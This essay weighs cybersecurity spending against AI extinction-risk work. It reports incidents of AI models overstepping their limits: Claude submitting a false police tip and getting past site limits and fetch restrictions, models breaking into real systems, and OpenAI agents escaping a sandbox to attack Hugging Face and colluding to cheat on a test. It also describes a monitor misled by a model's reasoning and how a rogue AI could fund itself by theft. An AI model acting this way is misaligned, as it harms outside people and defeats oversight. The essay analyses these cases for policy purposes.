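Jon Lindsay, who studies security and international affairs at Georgia Tech, thinks the whole subject is overblown. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (24 November 2025), he put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He uses AGI to mean a single system that exceeds human abilities in every area.

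He argues partly from motives. AI companies attract investment by promising superintelligence, and safety rules would make it harder for new companies to compete with them. Defence contractors benefit from fear of a Chinese victory. He also thinks forecasts like *AI 2027* look precise but depend on dubious assumptions. His deepest objection is that computers don't care about anything, so they can't make the commitments that human judgement requires.

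Lindsay wrote almost a year before METR's estimate, and before any model had completed AISI's simulated attacks, so his doubts about the evidence of progress need updating. His philosophical objection doesn't depend on that evidence. But an AI doesn't have to care about anything to break into a computer, and it could be dangerous without outperforming people at everything. The AI Futures Project's milestone is also narrower than his, since AI would only have to outperform people at AI research.

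Lindsay's point about motives is good, but it applies to cybersecurity too. Frenos and Booz Allen, which ran two of the tests on industrial systems, both sell security services. Lindsay also says that people exaggerate the danger of catastrophic cyberwar and neglect everyday espionage. Most of the dangers he would put first are failures of ordinary organisations, such as generals trusting automated weapons too much, or a financial crisis when investors lose faith in AI. So someone can agree with him about extinction without agreeing that water utilities should be the priority.

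### Is cyber harm too small to lead?

Some people who take AI risk seriously doubt that criminals using AI could do damage comparable to extinction. They find damage of $10 billion to $100 billion a year easy to imagine, but not damage above $1 trillion a year for several years in a row. They also don't think human hackers could threaten humanity's existence.

People who make this argument expect defenders to respond as the damage grows. Technology companies together worth more than $10 trillion would lose much of that value if ordinary security stopped working, so they would spend heavily to prevent it. A company that spends $100 million searching its own software for flaws should find most of the flaws a gang could find for $10 million. Many owners have neglected security because attacks seldom cost them much, so they still have plenty of easy improvements to make. And the states that could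 do the most damage usually hold back outside wartime.

The loss figures are mostly consistent with this. American losses reported to the FBI grew by 26% in 2025, to about $21 billion. At that rate, they would reach $1 trillion in about 17 years, or in about 12 years if we start from Gallup's estimate of $68 billion in scam losses. Worldwide losses would reach $1 trillion sooner, but not in the next few years if growth is steady. A sudden jump would have to come from something the trend doesn't include, such as a self-spreading attack on the scale Healey fears.

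The prediction that defenders will respond is only partly right. French shops disconnected most of their exposed refrigeration controllers, but only after the attack. Companies with trillions to lose, such as Microsoft, will mainly protect their own products, and their financial interest gives nobody a reason to go and secure a pump station in Minnesota.

The sceptics are probably right that human hackers are very unlikely to cause extinction. But the next dollar can still be better spent on a smaller problem if it solves more of that problem. Cutting losses of $100 billion a year by a tenth would save $10 billion a year. The sceptics also make an exception for two narrower dangers, an AI that copies itself out of its developer's computers and a state that uses cyberweapons to dominate its rivals. They would treat these separately because the defences against them differ from those against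 ordinary crime.

### A large industry with poor customers

Another objection is that the world already spends so much on security that a little more won't help. In early 2024, Newman estimated this spending to be in the low hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the total is $200 billion, an extra $1 billion adds only 0.5%.

There is no equally good estimate of total spending on AI safety research, because companies do much of it and the line between making a model safe and making it useful is unclear. For example, a company could count training a model to follow instructions more reliably as either. The total is certainly a small fraction of spending on cybersecurity. If it were $1 billion a year (an invented figure), another $1 billion would double it.

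The size of a field's existing budget matters because extra spending usually brings diminishing returns. If each doubling of the budget achieves about the same amount of progress, the first extra dollar pays for 200 times as large a share of a doubling in a $1 billion field as in a $200 billion one. For that dollar to do as much good in security, a doubling there would have to be worth 200 times as much as a doubling in the smaller field.

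But the $200 billion is spread across many separate budgets. Banks and technology companies spend most of their security money on themselves, which does little for a village waterworks. Barak makes the same point about hospitals and city halls, which often can't afford full-time staff to install patches, let alone watch their networks day and night. The $600 million a year in the Klobuchar-Schiff bill would add only 0.3% to the $200 billion, but these organisations' own security budgets may be close to zero, so the money might pay for the first specialist to examine some of their systems.

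Total funding for AI safety could also hide a shortage, because a large company may have plenty of money for safety work on its own models while outside investigators have little.

Barak expects AI to solve part of this problem for poor organisations, because an AI agent could install patches and monitor a small charity's network for far less than a human team costs. That seems realistic for office computers, but it is riskier for machinery, where an AI's mistake can do permanent damage, as one did to Forescout's controller. An agent with permission to change every system would also be a valuable target, and attackers can sometimes trick AI agents into following hidden instructions.

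### Does talk of extinction distract people?

People who work on present harms often complain that warnings about extinction take attention away from them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research network. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

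Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about its immediate effects on society, and others read about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about different dangers. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, participants who had just read about catastrophe should have worried less about such harms.

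The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms, which worried them much more. The experiments averaged 3,600 participants each, so a large distraction effect would have been hard to miss. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn’t be ‘either-or.’"

The experiments are good evidence about what people worry about after reading a headline, but weaker evidence about what governments and funders do. A person can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, but a legislature has limited days in session, and an engineer who spends an afternoon investigating escaping models can't also spend it checking bug reports. Months of coverage could also have a different effect from a few headlines.

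Warnings about extinction probably have more trouble getting the public's attention than warnings about cybersecurity. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Campaigners can use these results to choose a message, but funders can't use them to judge which danger is greater.

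### Would better security hold back a rogue AI?

There is also an argument that the two camps want much the same thing. An AI that escaped its developers would probably need computing power and money, and it might get them as criminals do, by breaking into accounts and running scams. If so, anything that makes such crime less profitable would also slow down the AI.

The argument compares such an AI to an infectious disease, which dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person. For an AI that lives on stolen money, the equivalent is:

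growth ratio = money gained per break-in ÷ money spent per break-in

To use invented numbers, suppose the AI spends $500 on computing for each account it takes over, and steals $100 a day until somebody locks the account. If that takes ten days, it gains $1,000, so the ratio of gains to spending is 2. After ten rounds of reinvestment, it has about 1,000 times its original money. If somebody locks each account after four days, it gains only $400. The ratio is then 0.8, and after ten rounds it has about 11% of its original money. Responding faster can therefore be enough to stop the AI's money from growing, even if defenders don't prevent every theft. One proposal is an emergency line for reporting hacked accounts, which would quickly pass each report to whoever can lock the account.

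Basic defence works best against an AI that is not much more capable than a human criminal. An AI that could solve Zero Energy on its own might find flaws that nobody has reported to a hotline. It also might not need to steal anything if a company had already given it computers, money and permission to act. In *AI 2027*, the dangerous events happen inside the AI company, where the models are building their successors.

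Much also depends on which systems the defenders protect:

| Measure | Effect on ordinary crime and sabotage | Effect on a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a pump controller off the internet | Protects the town's water | Removes one target, but doesn't limit the AI's money or computing power |
| Patching widely used software | Protects everyone who installs the update | Closes a route into many computers, possibly including the developer's |
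| Checking identities and large payments | Prevents some fraud | Makes it harder to get money and open accounts |
| Isolating the computers used to test AI | Prevents accidental attacks on outsiders | Helps to keep the AI where its developers can stop it |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Keeps a powerful model away from criminals | Makes it harder for the AI to copy itself elsewhere |

Someone worried mainly about a rogue AI would start at the bottom of the table, rather than at the top with those worried mainly about attacks on hospitals and scams against pensioners. Lifland and colleagues, for example, expect that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the weights. Preventing that theft is a cybersecurity problem, but a grant to rural water systems would not help with it.

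### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Both concerns came together in several incidents this year, in which AI models did things on other people's computers that nobody had asked for. The mildest are in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. It describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
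- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects.

One of them still upset people. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that it filled in a form about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area, and left the name and contact fields empty (Prokerala, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). Police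 responded that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

These cases are partly ordinary security problems. A patch would have removed the flaw on the server, and Claude could not have reached any of the sites without an internet connection. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Taking a refrigeration controller offline is the same remedy, except that it disconnects the vulnerable system rather than the dangerous one.

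Security can't deal with the rest of the problem. A police website has to accept tips from strangers, and a firewall can't detect false ones. A developer can isolate a model during testing but not once it is on sale, because customers want AI agents that can use the internet. The model then has to recognise that it shouldn't submit the tip.

Anthropic had already disclosed four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic later concluded that isolating the tests properly would have prevented all four incidents. It also found that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet,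 and had kept pursuing the task when this could do harm. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 couldn't get the phone number it needed to register an email address, so it found an email service that didn't require one.

At AISI, the internet connection was deliberate. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. Because the access was intended, a checklist of basic controls would not have caught the problem unless somebody had first decided that the access was too dangerous.

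### The attack on Hugging Face

A more alarming case occurred in July 2026, during a test of the hacking ability of OpenAI's models. The models broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers, as Willison (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

OpenAI had tried to isolate the test, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Installing every available patch would therefore not have stopped them, though closer monitoring might have. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the incident and found that about 1,200 AI agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 took part in the attack (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into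 OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). OpenAI had missed several chances to notice, the first in late May.

This fits Barak's view in one respect, because the agents were still trying to do well on the test they had been given. It is less reassuring about cooperation between models. Barak's essay, written before OpenAI admitted responsibility, argued that a model doing a task and a model monitoring it would not conspire, because they have different instructions. The agents' cooperation doesn't disprove this, since they had similar goals, but it shows that large numbers of agents can organise without permission. A monitor can also fail without conspiring. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, one kind would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the target was simulated.

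The companies have responded with both kinds of work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers security and monitoring as well as alignment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that, when a model appears to be breaking out of a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An AI safety budget could reasonably pay for such measures, and a security specialist would recognise most of them. But they are very different from basic infrastructure defence, such as securing a rural pumping station.

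### What $1 billion might buy

Suppose a funder could spend $1 billion on either basic defence or preventing extinction from AI. If basic defence cut the $21 billion in annual American losses by 5%, it would save $1.05 billion a year. If the work on extinction lowered the risk by one in a million, it would save an average of 8,200 of the 8.2 billion people alive. At $10 million per life, close to the value that American regulators use, that is worth $82 billion, even without counting future generations.

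The second option looks about 78 times better, but only because the example assumes that the money works:

| What the $1 billion achieves | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Losses fall by 5% for one year | $1.05 billion |
| Losses fall by 5% for five years | $5.25 billion |
| Losses fall by 1% for one year | $0.21 billion |
| Extinction risk certainly falls by one in a million | $82 billion |
| 10% chance that the risk falls by one in a million, otherwise no change | $8.2 billion |
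| 1% chance that the risk falls by one in a million, otherwise no change | $0.82 billion |

With a 1% chance of success, the extinction project is worth $0.82 billion, less than one year of the 5% cut in losses. The project could also do harm, for example if research meant to make AI safer helped a company build more powerful models sooner. If it had a 50.5% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49.5% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit would still be $0.82 billion.

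Reducing the risk by one in a million is a modest goal only if the total risk is much larger than that. If there is a 50% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 (the middle of the AI Futures Project's range), and such AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, the total risk is 0.5%, or 5,000 in a million. The goal is then to remove only a five-thousandth of the risk, which $1 billion might well achieve. If Lindsay is right, the total risk may already be less than one in a million, in which case no amount of money could reduce it by that much.

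The 5% reduction also needs justification. Most of the $21 billion is fraud, so spending the money on firewalls would hardly reduce that total. The British refund rule suggests that larger cuts are possible, but it may not have caused the whole 21% fall in losses, and it doesn't cover the cryptocurrency payments common in American investment fraud. Money spent on water systems would barely change the $21 billion, even if it prevented a disaster.

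A funder can find out whether losses fell by 5% by giving some banks or towns the help first and comparing them with the rest. No experiment could detect a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction, so people who fund work on that risk have to rely on indirect measures, such as how often a model does something harmful in a test. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave on the real internet.
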